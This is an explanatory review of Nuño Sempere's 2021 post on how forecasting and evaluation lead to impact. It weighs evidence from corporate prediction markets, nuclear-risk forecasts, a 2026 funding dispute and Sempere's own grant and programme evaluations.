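# Nuño Sempere's "Pathways to impact for forecasting and evaluation" and how its claims held up

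## What the post claims

Forecasting means giving explicit probabilities for future events and later checking them against what happened. A forecaster might put 30% on a government falling before the end of the year. After a few hundred such forecasts, anyone can check whether about 30% of the events given a 30% chance happened. Much of this happens on forecasting platforms, websites such as Metaculus and Good Judgment Open that collect probabilities from many people. Evaluation means judging how valuable a project, grant, organisation or piece of research is or was. Both have a following in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good.

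Nuño Sempere's *Pathways to impact for forecasting and evaluation* is a short attempt to set out how forecasts and evaluations lead to good outcomes. They do little good by themselves, since an accurate probability has no effect if nobody acts on it, and a careful evaluation of a charity has none if neither the charity nor its donors read it. Sempere posted it on the EA Forum, effective altruism's discussion site, on 25 November 2021, with a note at the top that it represented his views "after thinking about this for a few days".

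At the time, Sempere and Ozzie Gooen were the only two people at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a nonprofit that builds tools and does research for estimation and forecasting. Gooen had started it in 2019. In *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* (2026), he recalled that projects combining software with the study of how people form beliefs had then seemed to him neglected and promising, with researchers as the main users. In late 2021 the two were working on QURI's strategy. Sempere wrote the post as part of that work and invited comments, which he said might change QURI's focus for the coming year.

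### Theories of change

A pathway to impact is a chain of causes that leads from an activity to a benefit in the world. An organisation's theory of change is its account of how its work is meant to reach its goals, and it consists of one or more such pathways. The pathway is easy to trace for a charity that hands out malaria nets, because the nets go over beds, fewer mosquitoes bite, and fewer children die. It is harder to trace for research. Aidan Alexander (2023), in *Nailing the basics*, gives an example of a bad theory of change for a research organisation, which is to review the literature, find insights that seem useful, and publish them. This pathway ends at publication and doesn't include anyone doing anything differently as a result.

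The idea that researchers should draw these chains had come up in EA before Sempere's post. Michael Aird's *Do research organisations make theory of change diagrams?* (2020) appeared on the same forum sixteen months earlier, just after he had left a research group that had made one. At first he knew of only two public examples from research organisations, but by December 2020 he had found six. Aird thought a diagram could help an organisation drop a line of research that fascinated its staff but led nowhere, choose its audience, and find things to measure on the way to a goal that can't be measured directly. He also thought that making one takes time, might clarify nothing, and could lead an organisation to neglect good work that doesn't fit the diagram.

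Aird got conflicting answers, and the disagreement matters for QURI. Max Daniel argued that nearly every organisation should plan explicitly, mainly because planning improves its leaders' thinking. He expected less benefit from outside feedback, and wanted plans made public chiefly because publicity makes leaders work harder on them. Lukas Gloor, who had worked at a small research organisation, was doubtful. He argued that when an organisation has hired people for their ability to set priorities, a diagram tediously records what they already know, in too simple a form to be useful. He thought writing one might still help a group that lacked a shared view of its aims. Michael Plant of the Happier Lives Institute, which had one of the two diagrams Aird knew of, described making it as painful but worthwhile, because he thought team members would otherwise have had different plans in mind.

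### The forecasting diagram

Sempere drew one diagram of boxes and arrows for forecasting and another for evaluation, and bolded the pathways he guessed were the main ones. A reader could reject those guesses and still accept the rest of the diagrams. His text explains the main pathways but not most of the boxes. In the comments, one reader refers to boxes called "track record" and "model of the world", and another discusses the phrase "epistemic health", which is probably also the label of a box.

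Sempere describes two main pathways to impact for forecasting. One is improving decisions, which requires that a forecast change someone's estimate of an uncertain event their choice depends on, that the new estimate change the choice, and that the result be better than it would have been. An accurate forecast may have no effect if it confirms what the decision-maker already believed.

In the other main pathway, forecasting identifies people who are good at it and allows them, in Sempere's words, "to go on to do valuable stuff in the world". A contest about trivial events would serve this purpose as well as one about pandemics, so long as the skill it identifies carries over to more important work and somebody notices the winners. Sempere won the 2020 season of the platform CSET-Foretell in a team with Misha Yagudin and Eli Lifland, both of whom he thanks in the post. *Team achievements*,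 a record kept by their forecasting group, Samotsvety, gives their relative score as −0.912 and the runners-up's as −0.062, where lower is better. They won again in 2021 by a larger margin.

Sempere places what he calls secondary pathways below these two, and both lead to better judgment across whole communities. In the first, "legible" forecasting expertise, meaning skill that outsiders can recognise, improves a community's judgment, presumably because a public record of scores helps the community decide whom to listen to. In the second, individual forecasters improve the judgment of the people around them. The post does not explain how, though colleagues might pick up the habit of putting numbers on their beliefs.

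People who share Sempere's general view can still disagree with his ranking. *Bottlenecks to more impactful crowd forecasting*, an essay by another active forecaster, also ranks decisions first but treats vetting people as a minor route. In the comments on Sempere's post, Yagudin said forecasting had made him defer less to community consensus, and another reader proposed that institutions adopt rules tying decisions to reliable forecasts. Sempere was "fairly skeptical" that national governments would change.

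### The evaluation diagram

In the chain for evaluation, an evaluation first finds criticisms or possible improvements, or it makes people's intuitive thinking systematic. This then leads to better execution, where people do a better job on a project they were going to do anyway, or to better prioritization, where money and labour move to more valuable projects.

Evaluation can improve how well a project is executed. For example, an evaluator might find that students drop out of a charity's course for young researchers in the third week because the reading list is too long. The staff could then shorten the list, and more students would finish. Evaluation can also improve prioritization. If the evaluator scored the course against four others on the same criteria, a funder who had relied on general impressions might move a grant to one of the other courses. The money would then do more good,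 even though the original course was no better than before.

Sempere writes that one might hope for evaluation to improve projects through criticism and better execution, but that in practice this "might not materialize". Influence over a project's funding and labour might therefore matter more. He hedges both claims and offers no evidence for either, though the steps each route requires do give the comparison some support. Criticism improves a project only if the evaluator correctly identifies a fault that the staff can fix, and the staff accept the verdict and find the time to act on it. To redirect money, an evaluator needs only to persuade whoever holds it, but this helps only if a better project exists and has room for the money.

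Sempere also acknowledges that evaluations can have no effect or do harm. His chief worry is that people will take noisy evaluations too seriously and outsource "too much of their thinking to imperfect evaluators". A noisy evaluation is one whose verdict depends a good deal on chance, such as which documents the evaluator happened to read, which assumption went into the model, or who did the scoring. A bad evaluation would do the most damage through the pathway that Sempere expects to do the most good, which is informing funders' decisions. A project's staff know their own work and can reject a mistaken criticism, but funders who rely on an evaluator because they lack that knowledge will carry the mistake into their grants.

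Sempere was less worried that nobody would care. He wrote that readers had received some of his own evaluations fairly warmly and that funders seemed keen to pay for more. This is weak evidence, as a commenter named Linch told him two months later, because paying for an evaluation is different from acting on it.

### Software and QURI itself

A minute after publishing, Sempere added a comment with more diagrams, including one for software and one for QURI, and said he was "significantly less satisfied" with them. He found the software pathway abstract, so he added an approximation of why one program, Metaforecast, "is or could be valuable".

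Metaforecast was a free search tool that Sempere had led at QURI, with Gooen's support. The two made the case for it in *Introducing Metaforecast* (March 2021). Forecasting platforms had multiplied, and they asked similar questions in different words and reported the answers as odds, probabilities or whole distributions. This scattered the information and made it much less useful to anyone who only wanted an answer. Metaforecast fetched the current figures every day from more than ten platforms and made them searchable in one place. At launch it covered about 2,100 active questions, some 1,200 of them from Metaculus.

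Gathering the numbers turned out to be easier than saying what they were worth. A Metaculus question with 2,000 predictions plainly deserves more trust than one with three, but it is much less clear how the one with three compares with a betting market on which people have traded £1,000. Sempere and Gooen fell back on a rating of one to five stars, which they derived from the judgment of volunteers who knew the platforms. As a pathway, then, the tool adds a link at the front of the forecasting diagram: more people find a forecast, and have some idea how far to trust it. Whether any good follows still depends on what they do with it, which may be why Sempere found software hard to draw on its own. (QURI has since decided to wind Metaforecast down.)

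The diagram for QURI posed a similar difficulty. Sempere thought the organisation's pathway was just the sum of the pathways for its forecasting, evaluation, research and software work, perhaps adjusted for things like mentorship, coordination and help with funding. Gooen called it "a good pass" and said he would change a few details.

### What the diagrams were for

Sempere expected most of the benefit of the diagrams to come from the clarity a person gains by drawing them. He also imagined that explicit steps and assumptions would make his work and QURI's easier for outsiders to follow, and so to criticise. He thought the diagrams might also be useful to Metaculus, other platforms, and people thinking of commissioning an evaluation. He recommended drawing them over time, returning to add what seems missing, rather than in one sitting.

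Gooen, who had seen an earlier version, replied publicly the same evening. He agreed with many of the details and said that the exercise had helped to get QURI, "which is just the two of us now", on the same page. This is slight evidence against Gloor's doubt about small organisations, or at least for the exception Gloor had allowed. But Gooen is one of the two people involved, and their agreement doesn't show that they made better choices.

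Gooen was much more critical of the diagrams' form. He would have had the arrows run from left to right and turn at right angles, cut the number of boxes by perhaps 30%, and used a neater diagram editor. Some of the choices about which cause leads to which also felt "fairly ad-hoc" to him, even where each made sense in isolation. He thought the diagrams could help a few people grasp the main factors but would hardly win broad support, and he did not blame anyone who took one look and moved on. In the discussion Aird started, Matt Lerner had described a worse case at a large American foundation, where staff filled page after page with small boxes. The result was too complicated to take in at a glance and still too simple to be accurate. Lerner wanted a limit of about twenty boxes.

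Aird himself added Sempere's post to his list of answers the next day, and copied Gooen's criticism in beneath it.

### The claims in testable form

Sempere does not quantify any of the post's claims or say how much more important a main pathway is than a secondary one. One can still restate the claims so that evidence could count for or against them.

1. Forecasts change decisions. This calls for cases in which somebody with a real choice to make chose differently because of a forecast, and for some idea of how common such cases are.

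2. Forecasting finds able people who go on to do valuable work. It is not enough that good forecasters later held good jobs; their record has to have helped them get there.

3. Forecasters and visible forecasting skill improve the judgment of whole communities, though this matters less than the effects on decisions and careers.

4. Evaluation does more good by moving money and labour than by improving the projects under evaluation. Here one would compare the grants that changed with the faults that got repaired.

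5. The greater danger in evaluation is that people trust noisy verdicts too much. If funders and staff mostly ignore evaluations, Sempere worried about the wrong thing.

6. Writing the pathways down is useful to the organisation that does it. For QURI this means that its later choice of projects should show some trace of the exercise.

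## Whether forecasts change decisions and find good people

### What a forecast is worth

An invented example shows how much a forecast's value depends on whether the decision-maker acts on it. A funder can pay for only one of two projects. Project A is sure to produce a benefit of 10, while Project B will produce 20 if it works and nothing if it fails. The funder thinks B has a 40% chance of working, and so is worth 8 on average, and chooses A.

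Suppose the funder can get a forecast about B before choosing, and the forecast is equally likely to lower that probability to 20% or raise it to 60%. At 20%, B is worth 4, so the funder stays with A and gains nothing. At 60%, B is worth 12, and switching to it gains 2. That happens half the time, so the forecast is worth 1 on average to a funder who always follows it and 0.1 to one who follows it one time in ten.

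Better accuracy does not easily make up for a forecast being ignored. A perfect forecast of whether B will work would be worth 4 to the funder who always listens, but only 0.4 to the one who listens one time in ten, which is less than the first funder gets from a rough one. A forecast that could only move the probability that B works to 35% or 45% would be worth nothing to either funder, because A would still be the better choice.

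### Governments and companies

In the comments on his 2021 post, Sempere wrote that people had been trying to bring forecasts into the US government "since at least 1964" and had mostly failed. He didn't explain the date, but he was almost certainly thinking of Sherman Kent, a CIA intelligence analyst he calls a "legendary figure" in his notes, *Brief history of human judgmental forecasting*. Kent (1964) argued in *Words of Estimative Probability* that phrases like "almost certainly" should have agreed numerical meanings. When a colleague complained that quoting odds would make the CIA sound like a bookie's shop, Kent replied that he would rather be a bookie than a poet. The CIA later wrote in a note on the essay that his efforts "did not prevail". According to Lawfare, a national security publication, later government experiments went well but still lapsed because of bureaucratic politics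 and inertia.

Sempere also knew how prediction markets had fared in companies. The month before he posted his diagrams, he had written a report with Misha Yagudin and Eli Lifland for Upstart, an AI lending firm that was curious about these markets. People in them trade contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 54 cents implies a probability of about 54%. In *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting*, Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland (2021) called better decisions the "core pathway to impact" and expected a market that changed no decisions to have almost no value, however accurate it was.

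Many of the markets they looked at were accurate. One at Siemens predicted that a software project would miss its deadline when the usual planning tools suggested that the firm could meet it. One at Hewlett-Packard forecast printer sales better than the company's own process. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) found that markets at Google, Ford and a third firm improved on the experts' forecasts, cutting the average squared error by up to 25%. But Hewlett-Packard seems to have stopped using its market when its collaboration with academics at Caltech ended, and Google stopped when its market's main advocates left, although it later started a new one.

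Yagudin and colleagues were much more confident that companies drop these markets than about why. The forecasts may have little effect on what managers do. A sales forecast doesn't itself increase sales, and managers may take the same steps to rescue a late project whatever the market predicts. Another possible reason is cost. The three guessed that the time Google's employees spent trading was worth about $1.5 million in wages, with a range of $50,000 to $15 million. The economist Robin Hanson has a more political explanation, that markets take away people's excuses and expose managers who predict badly.

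They advised Upstart against an internal market, with exceptions for limited uses and for economic questions that an outside platform could answer. Beyond that they disagreed. Sempere thought that if the markets were as good as advertised, Google and Microsoft would already depend on them. He also noticed that companies willingly buy statistical forecasts of sales and supply chains, which made him doubt Hanson's explanation. Yagudin worried about morale and preferred small contests among engineers. Lifland was unsure how much the companies' decisions to abandon markets showed about the markets' value, since managers might drop a useful tool because it undermined them or because its benefits were hard to measure. If he is right, the markets may have been more useful than their abandonment suggests, but this makes no difference to the pathway because companies don't base decisions on markets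 they have abandoned.

### The nuclear forecasts of 2022

Two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, many people in EA were debating whether to leave large cities. Samotsvety (2022) asked eight forecasters for the risk of dying in a nuclear explosion in London in the next month. The group broke the question into steps and combined the answers, leaving out the highest and lowest. It estimated a 0.067% chance of a nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO, an 18% chance that London would then be hit, a 25% chance that a well-informed resident would fail to get out first, and a 78% chance that someone still there would die. The product is about 24 in a million, with a range from 7 to 61. For someone with 50 years left to live, that is an expected loss of about ten hours. For most people, the lost work and trouble of leaving for a month would outweigh that, so the group did not recommend leaving.

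Advice to stay put can change the decision of a reader who was about to leave. One commenter had bought supplies and worked out where to shelter and when to move to the countryside, and said the hard part was knowing whether the risk was 1% or 0.001%. Another was deciding whether to leave New York. Both were grateful for the forecast, but neither said what they did next. A grant-maker valued the work enough to recommend paying for it after it was done.

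It is also hard to know whether following the advice was wise. Peter Scoblic, a nuclear specialist at the think tank New America, put the risk about ten times higher. He gave London a 65% chance of being hit once Russia and NATO had used nuclear weapons against each other, because he doubted that anyone could control the escalation, and he thought residents would find it much harder to get out. At ten times the risk, the expected loss is about four days, which makes the choice between staying and leaving much closer. Scoblic also feared that expressing nuclear war in lost hours would make it sound tame to policymakers. A month without a nuclear strike fits both estimates almost equally well, so it could not resolve the disagreement. In *Ukraine Post #8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called scoring rules and bets "essentially useless here".

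In October Samotsvety (2022) put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a year at 16%, and the chance of a strike on London in the next one to three months at about 0.02%. This time the group also advised readers to leave major cities if Russia used a tactical nuclear weapon in Ukraine. One commenter wrote that the work would save 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives careers advice, "a lot of time". That is good evidence that an organisation used the forecast, though it might have reached the same decision more slowly without it. Another commenter checked the individual answers for consistency and found that four of the seven forecasters failed at least two of three tests. Their estimates that Russia would use a nuclear weapon within a month ranged from 0.1% to 27%. Sempere replied that some of this was a result of working fast.

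### Agreeing in advance to follow the forecast

One way to stop people ignoring forecasts is to have them commit beforehand to acting on them. Josh Morrison, who proposed such rules in a comment on Sempere's post, suggested that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could authorise any drug that a forecaster with a reliable record gave more than a 95% chance of being approved, or of meeting some factual test such as efficacy. He thought courts and arbitrators might use forecasts in a similar way. In the invented example, a rule like this would make the funder who listens one time in ten listen every time.

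Morrison recognized the main difficulty, which is that people have a reason to corrupt a forecast once it decides something important. He thought it might be hard to build a system that could withstand this. A drug company with billions at stake would gain a great deal by moving an estimate from 93% to 96%. Forecasting approval has a further problem, because if a high forecast triggers approval, forecasters are partly predicting their own forecasts. Forecasting efficacy would be safer, provided somebody still ran the trials needed to check it. A rule that binds only the people who make it, such as Samotsvety's rule for leaving London, gives outsiders much less reason to cheat, but it doesn't help with institutions that are reluctant to use forecasts.

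### The 2026 dispute over funding

By 2026 Marcus Abramovitch was arguing that EA funders should stop funding forecasting. He estimated that they had spent nearly $100 million on it, though he didn't itemise the total. He said he could find hardly any case in which a forecast had led to a demonstrably better decision about something that mattered. Other causes had results to show, such as hens freed from cages and lives saved from malaria. He thought forecasting had survived because EAs enjoy it, and that it feels productive but is mostly a game. Abramovitch was once the top-ranked trader on Manifold and has made money on prediction markets, so he had some reputation to lose by saying this. He has also made grants in other areas, which compete for the same money.

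Josh Rosenberg, who had edited Scoblic's critique in 2022, argued against Abramovitch. He runs the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which he founded with the psychologist Philip Tetlock and others, and which depends on the funding that Abramovitch wanted to end. Rosenberg said FRI had influenced AI companies' policies on what safeguards their more capable models need, and had advised senior US national security officials, but that most of the details were confidential. His clearest public example is a tournament on existential risk, whose forecasters expected AI systems to reach top scores on most existing benchmarks within a few years. This helped persuade the funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, to invite proposals for better benchmarks, and it cited the tournament in its public explanation.

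This shows a forecast affecting a funding decision. But Coefficient Giving was already a large supporter of forecasting and uses it in its own grant-making, so it was about as receptive an audience as FRI could find. The confidential cases, which FRI's funders have seen, may be stronger, but outsiders can give them only limited weight. One critic pointed out that influence can also do harm. The superforecasters in the tournament, who had outstanding records on short-term questions, put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 1%. If that is far too low, as the critic believed, companies that listened to them may have made worse decisions.

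Adam Siegel agreed with Abramovitch that forecasts had mostly not changed decisions, but blamed the organisations. Siegel has sold forecasting software since 2006, first through Inkling Markets and then Cultivate Labs, and has worked on projects that EA funders paid for. He reviewed his records of more than 150 companies, government agencies and think tanks, and found none that had left because of the software, his staff or inaccurate predictions. They left because too few employees took part or because leaders did not use the results. In his experience, leaders welcome a forecast that supports what they already want to do and ignore one that doesn't. In the invented example, that is worse than listening one time in ten, because a funder who prefers A and accepts only the forecasts that favour A may follow half of them and gain nothing.

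Siegel's evidence is the broadest in the dispute, and it fits what happened at Google and Hewlett-Packard. It also implies that his own product was not at fault. But Yagudin and colleagues had found forecasting software clumsy, and two of the three could not keep up with Metaculus partly for that reason, so some of Siegel's missing participants may have stayed away because of the software. Siegel wanted funders to pay for work on getting forecasts used in decisions, including ways for leaders to agree in advance how a forecast will affect what they decide, which is close to Morrison's idea. His company has been moving into some of this work and now presents forecasts as part of a broader analysis.

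Abramovitch slightly overstated his case. Forbes reported during the pandemic that Metaculus forecasts had been useful to the local government in El Paso, and Metaculus also ran a tournament to support Virginia's health department. Still, the public list of changed decisions is short for this much spending, and few entries include an estimate of the benefit. Siegel's diagnosis doesn't justify the investment unless someone can show that money makes leaders listen, and he gave no example of that.

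Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026. It still makes what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI, so forecasting projects now have to compete for money with other work on the same problem. Its notice gave no reason for the closure, so the closure doesn't show that Coefficient Giving had come to agree with Abramovitch's view.

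Sempere had moved some way towards the critics too. In *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme*, Sempere (2026) called the weak connection to decisions "one of the biggest problems" forecasting and prediction markets have historically had. He compared them with shares in a company. Someone who expects a founder to succeed buys a stake, and that purchase is itself a decision that helps the founder. He thought prediction markets lack that link and so risk turning into casinos. He had reasons to find the comparison attractive, since a grant connected with his newsletter was not going to be renewed and he was investing in businesses himself. The remark is still striking, because he had put decisions at the top of his diagram.

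### Finding good people

The other main pathway in Sempere's diagram could work even if leaders ignored all forecasts. But forecasting would have to make people more capable or reveal ability that others would have missed, rather than merely attract people who would have succeeded anyway.

Yagudin lost his deference to community consensus after about six months of forecasting on two platforms, which is some evidence that forecasting changes people. He had wondered why so many other forecasters were bad while he did well without special effort, and he counted the change as a significant personal benefit. He describes a gain in justified confidence more than in skill, and it is uncertain how far that confidence should extend to other subjects. Beating casual forecasters on geopolitics is a good reason to trust one's own judgment on geopolitics, but a weaker reason to overrule specialists in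 another field.

Lifland, who was on the same winning team, doubts that a lot of practice helps much. He also thinks EAs overrate superforecasters. To earn the title through the public site Good Judgment Open, someone must make at least 100 forecasts and then pass a trial, and few people bother. Lifland guessed that 30 to 60% of full-time AI safety staff would qualify if they put in the time. He expected experienced grant-makers to beat superforecasters easily at predicting which grants will succeed. If he is right, a good score is decent evidence about an unknown candidate but adds little when an employer can already read the candidate's work.

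The careers that people cited in 2026 mostly don't settle whether forecasting helps find good people. Lifland went on to help write *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. Joel Becker, another former top trader on Manifold, joined METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and worked on its studies of how much AI tools help people. Abramovitch asked whether anyone had given such people opportunities because of their forecasting, and suspected that able people simply enjoy forecasting. Nobody in the exchange produced an employer who said that forecasting was the reason they had given Lifland or Becker an opportunity.

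A lawyer's case is less famous but better evidence. He wrote that he could never have become involved with Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, if he had not been among the best forecasters on Metaculus. He later co-wrote a report on how fast robot production could grow. Abramovitch objected that this was a forecasting job, and the lawyer answered that most of the report was research and data collection. The investment firm Bridgewater also runs a contest on Metaculus, and reportedly contacts high-scoring students at universities where it doesn't usually recruit. In both cases, good scores seem to have given people opportunities they would not otherwise have had, although working for an investment firm is probably not what Sempere meant by "valuable stuff".

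Sempere's own career partly supports the pathway. He started on public forecasting platforms, won tournaments with Samotsvety, and now runs Sentinel, a team that tries to anticipate and respond to large-scale risks and publishes a weekly brief on them. His record gives readers a reason to trust the brief, and the blogger Scott Alexander had publicly vouched for the group because of it. But Sempere was already working on forecasting at QURI when he won in 2021, so he was not discovered through the contests. Much of Sentinel's value also depends on somebody responding to its warnings, so the problem of getting forecasts to change decisions applies here too.

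Forecasting contests can find talented people cheaply. The blog Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419* (2026) reports the results of its previous annual contest with Metaculus, which drew 2,975 participants and paid the leading ones about $100 each. The winner, Peter Wildeford, already led two EA organisations, so the contest revealed little about him. It was more useful for finding the next four people, none of whom the blog's author knew. He offered to publicise their work.

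### When accurate forecasts become cheap

Bots came 9th and 11th in the same contest. Astral Codex Ten also cites work from FRI suggesting that bots would overtake human forecasters in late 2026. Rosenberg expected AI to make good forecasts more than a hundred times cheaper, and to let officials ask their exact question to a system that had read their confidential documents.

If leaders ignore forecasts, better accuracy alone will change little, as the perfect forecast in the invented example shows. Making forecasts cheaper does more. If the original forecast costs 0.5 to produce, it is worth buying for the funder who always follows it, but not for the funder who gains only 0.1 from it. At a cost of 0.005, it is worth buying for both. Cheap forecasts could therefore pay for themselves in many organisations that seldom act on them, but each would still gain only a tenth of what it could.

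AI also removes one of the two causes Siegel found for clients leaving, since a bot doesn't need employees to take part. It may ease the trouble Yagudin and colleagues had with questions, because a manager can try twenty versions of a question at almost no cost and keep the one that is relevant to the decision. Sempere's observation about statistical sales forecasts is encouraging here, as companies do use cheap predictions that fit a routine decision. But Siegel's other cause remains, because leaders who don't want to hear the answer can dismiss a machine's forecast at least as easily as one from their own staff.

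Accurate, widely available bots could weaken the talent pathway. Once anyone can enter a bot's answers under their own name, a high rank may show only that they had access to a good bot. Organisers who want to find able people would then have to watch them work or ask for their reasoning, so the contest would save them much less effort.

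## Whether evaluations improve projects or funding

Sempere expected evaluations to do more good by influencing funding than by improving how projects were carried out, and he worried more that people would trust evaluations too much than that they would ignore them. His own evaluations are a good test of these guesses because he published several within a year of the post, and in one case the funder wrote down what it did with the result.

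### The reviews of June 2021

The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants to people and projects that might improve the distant future, many of them concerned with risks from AI. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, a study Gooen suggested, Sempere (2021) examined how two rounds of its grants, from November 2018 and April 2019, had turned out. He searched briefly for each grantee on Google and two forums, and consulted few other people. He skipped five grants because of possible conflicts of interest. Of the other 23, worth $803,650 in total, six had gone better than expected and five about as expected. Three had fallen short of what he thought the fund had hoped for, three had failed, and six had left too little information to judge.

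Sempere described this as a success rate of 30 to 40%, and part of him found it disappointing. Counting dollars and treating the six unknown grants as failures gives 40%. Counting grants instead gives 48%, or 65% if the unknown ones are left out. Sempere followed up on some of the grants and learned that a few grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find, so the low figure probably understates the fund's success. The fund looks mediocre or fairly good depending on how one counts grantees who put little online.

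Individual verdicts had similar problems. Robert Miles received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment, and his average views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, but he couldn't measure whether the videos produced researchers, donors or some wider change, which he said was what mattered. To evaluate a $50,000 grant to a community centre in Moscow, he relied heavily on the organiser's own account, partly because the centre's website was in Russian.

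Sempere kept most of the verdicts private because a mistaken one could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk. This mostly prevented the evaluations from improving how grantees carried out their projects, since grantees can't act on criticism they haven't read. He showed the full version to some of the fund's managers, and some found it at least somewhat useful. Its clearest lesson was that grantees with experience in the kind of work they proposed had done much better. Managers who didn't already believe this could use it when choosing grants.

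A week later, Sempere (2021) evaluated whole organisations in *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, to see how useful a more quantified format would be for groups that work mainly on humanity's long-term future. He listed the questions an evaluator would need to answer for each organisation and gave tentative answers. He did not rank the organisations or produce estimates like GiveWell's, which compare global health charities by how much good each does per dollar.

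The evaluations' results depended a lot on the evaluator. A model from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which studies how to produce food after a catastrophe such as a nuclear war, gave about 95% confidence that extra money for its field would do more good than extra money for AI safety. Sempere put his own numbers into a similar model and got about 50%. He also skimmed the past work of researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. He judged about 14 of them "unaligned or unproductive" and five aligned with his priorities, and was unsure about four. Commenters called this sorting "almost unfairly subjective".

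Sempere told readers not to use the evaluations in real decisions as they stood. He also reported that his earlier review of the fund's grants had two significant errors and about six minor ones, and that his evaluation of ten prize-winning forum posts had significant errors in at least three. A reader who took these warnings seriously would have moved very little money because of his evaluations.

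### The EA Wiki

Sempere next evaluated the EA Wiki, an encyclopedia of EA ideas on the EA Forum. Pablo Stafforini ran the wiki with a grant from the EA Infrastructure Fund. He and Max Daniel, who chaired the fund, asked Sempere whether Stafforini should continue and whether the fund should renew the grant. Sempere (2021) published his answer, *External Evaluation of the EA Wiki*, less than three weeks after the diagrams.

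The wiki had cost about $51,200 for some 115,000 words, which was cheap compared with commercial writing. Stafforini had written more than half of the words. But readers together spent only about 34 hours a week on the wiki, while Stafforini spent 20 to 35 hours a week working on it. Sempere thought this was a bad trade because Stafforini was more experienced than most of his readers. Volunteers had contributed little. Among participants in an editing festival, Stafforini had made 2,142 edits, Michael Aird 734, and the next most active person 49.

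Sempere still thought the wiki was worth funding, mainly for what it might become. He thought Stafforini might find more ambitious work, and would have liked him to try related projects and longer articles rather than add more very short entries. The first published version of the evaluation also contained traffic figures implying that nearly all forum visitors used the wiki. Sempere corrected the figures after someone who worked for the forum's owner noticed the problem.

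The fund renewed the grant but changed how Stafforini would divide his time. *September-December 2021*, the report on that round of grants by Daniel, Hutchinson and colleagues, lists $31,300 for five months, with Stafforini spending 80% of his time on the wiki and 20% exploring other projects. They based these terms on Sempere's evaluation, their own impressions of the wiki, and conversations with Stafforini. So an evaluation did change how someone spent his time, by influencing a funding decision. There is no comparable evidence that the wiki's articles improved.

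The effect was small, since a fifth of the grant is about $6,300, or one month of Stafforini's work. The evaluation took Sempere 50 to 80 hours, and he estimated its cost at about $4,000, of which the fund paid $1,700. Unless the month led Stafforini to something much better than the wiki, the evaluation barely paid for itself. Circumstances were also unusually favourable, because Stafforini had asked for the review himself and had been suffering from something like burnout, so he might have wanted time to consider other work anyway.

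### Criminal justice reform

From 2013 to 2021, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave about $200 million to criminal justice reform in the United States. In *A Critical Review of Open Philanthropy's Bet On Criminal Justice Reform*, Sempere (2022) argued that this was probably a poor choice for anyone trying to do the most good, and that Open Philanthropy could have realised it sooner.

He measured benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health. His main model assumed that spending $2 billion to $20 billion would have a 1 to 10% chance of cutting the prison population by 25 to 75%, and would bring the change forward by 5 to 50 years. He multiplied this by the number of prisoners and by the harm of a year in prison, which he put at 0.2 to 6 QALYs, then reduced the total somewhat because other people also contribute to reform. He estimated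 a cost of $1,300 to $290,000 per QALY, with an average of $76,000. His range for the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, was $90 to $800, entirely below the range for prison reform.

Six days after publishing, Sempere added a correction because commenters had pointed out that he was using the wrong average. For example, suppose $100 is equally likely to buy 1 QALY or 100. The cost per QALY is then either $100 or $1, which averages about $50. But someone who makes this bet many times gets about 50 QALYs for each $100, at roughly $2 each. Dividing the average cost by the average benefit avoids this error, and it reduced Sempere's figure for prison reform from $76,000 to $8,160.

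Prison reform still looked about 33 times as expensive as bed nets, so Sempere's main conclusion survived, but a secondary one became much weaker. He had also compared one of the more promising projects, the campaign to close the Rikers Island jail in New York, with GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people. On the first averages, the Rikers campaign cost more than five times as much per QALY. After the correction, it cost $837 per QALY and GiveDirectly cost $690, a difference far too small for such rough models to establish. A funder who had rejected the Rikers campaign in the first week because of the first averages would have trusted a noisy evaluation too much.

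The models also left out a good deal, including prison savings and any crimes committed by people released early, though Sempere tried to add both in an appendix. In 2020, Open Philanthropy programme officer Chloe Cockburn said the organisation had estimated the work to be about a quarter as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities. Another critic thought QALYs were the wrong measure at this stage, because the grants were meant to build a movement that could win cost-effective reforms later. That may be right, but it makes the grants very hard to judge until much later, and a funder has to decide before then.

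Open Philanthropy had already left criminal justice reform before the review, so the review cannot have caused it to leave. *Our Criminal Justice Reform Program Is Now an Independent Organization* announced in 2021, after more than a year of internal discussions, that the programme's staff were moving to a new organisation, Just Impact, with about $50 million over three and a half years. Sempere described this in the review but complained about the delay, since by his count Open Philanthropy had given another $100 million after concluding in 2019 that GiveWell's top charities were hard to beat. The review could still have affected whether Just Impact got more money later, or how Open Philanthropy left its next cause.

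This history is better evidence for the funding route than anything Sempere's own evaluations achieved. Open Philanthropy said it was impressed by the criminal justice team and thought the project was going well, but it moved its future grants elsewhere, partly because GiveWell's charities looked like a better option. However, Open Philanthropy had once been part of GiveWell and already trusted its methods, and it still took about two years to act, so an outside critic with a rough model could expect to wait longer.

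### How much estimates vary

Sempere had hoped to produce evaluations with less effort by asking well-informed people to compare projects directly. *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (Sempere 2022) describes the first of two experiments in 2022. Sempere asked six researchers to value 15 pieces of research, which ranged from a forum comment to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. Each researcher spent one to two hours using an app to compare the works two at a time, estimating how many times as valuable one was as the other.

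The evaluators ranked the works in fairly similar orders but disagreed enormously about how much more valuable some were than others. Fin Moorhouse rated the most valuable work at about 100,000 times the value of the least valuable, while Gavin Leech put the ratio at several trillion. A funder can use a ranking to choose the best of several projects at the same price, but needs to know their relative values to decide whether one project is worth ten times the price of another.

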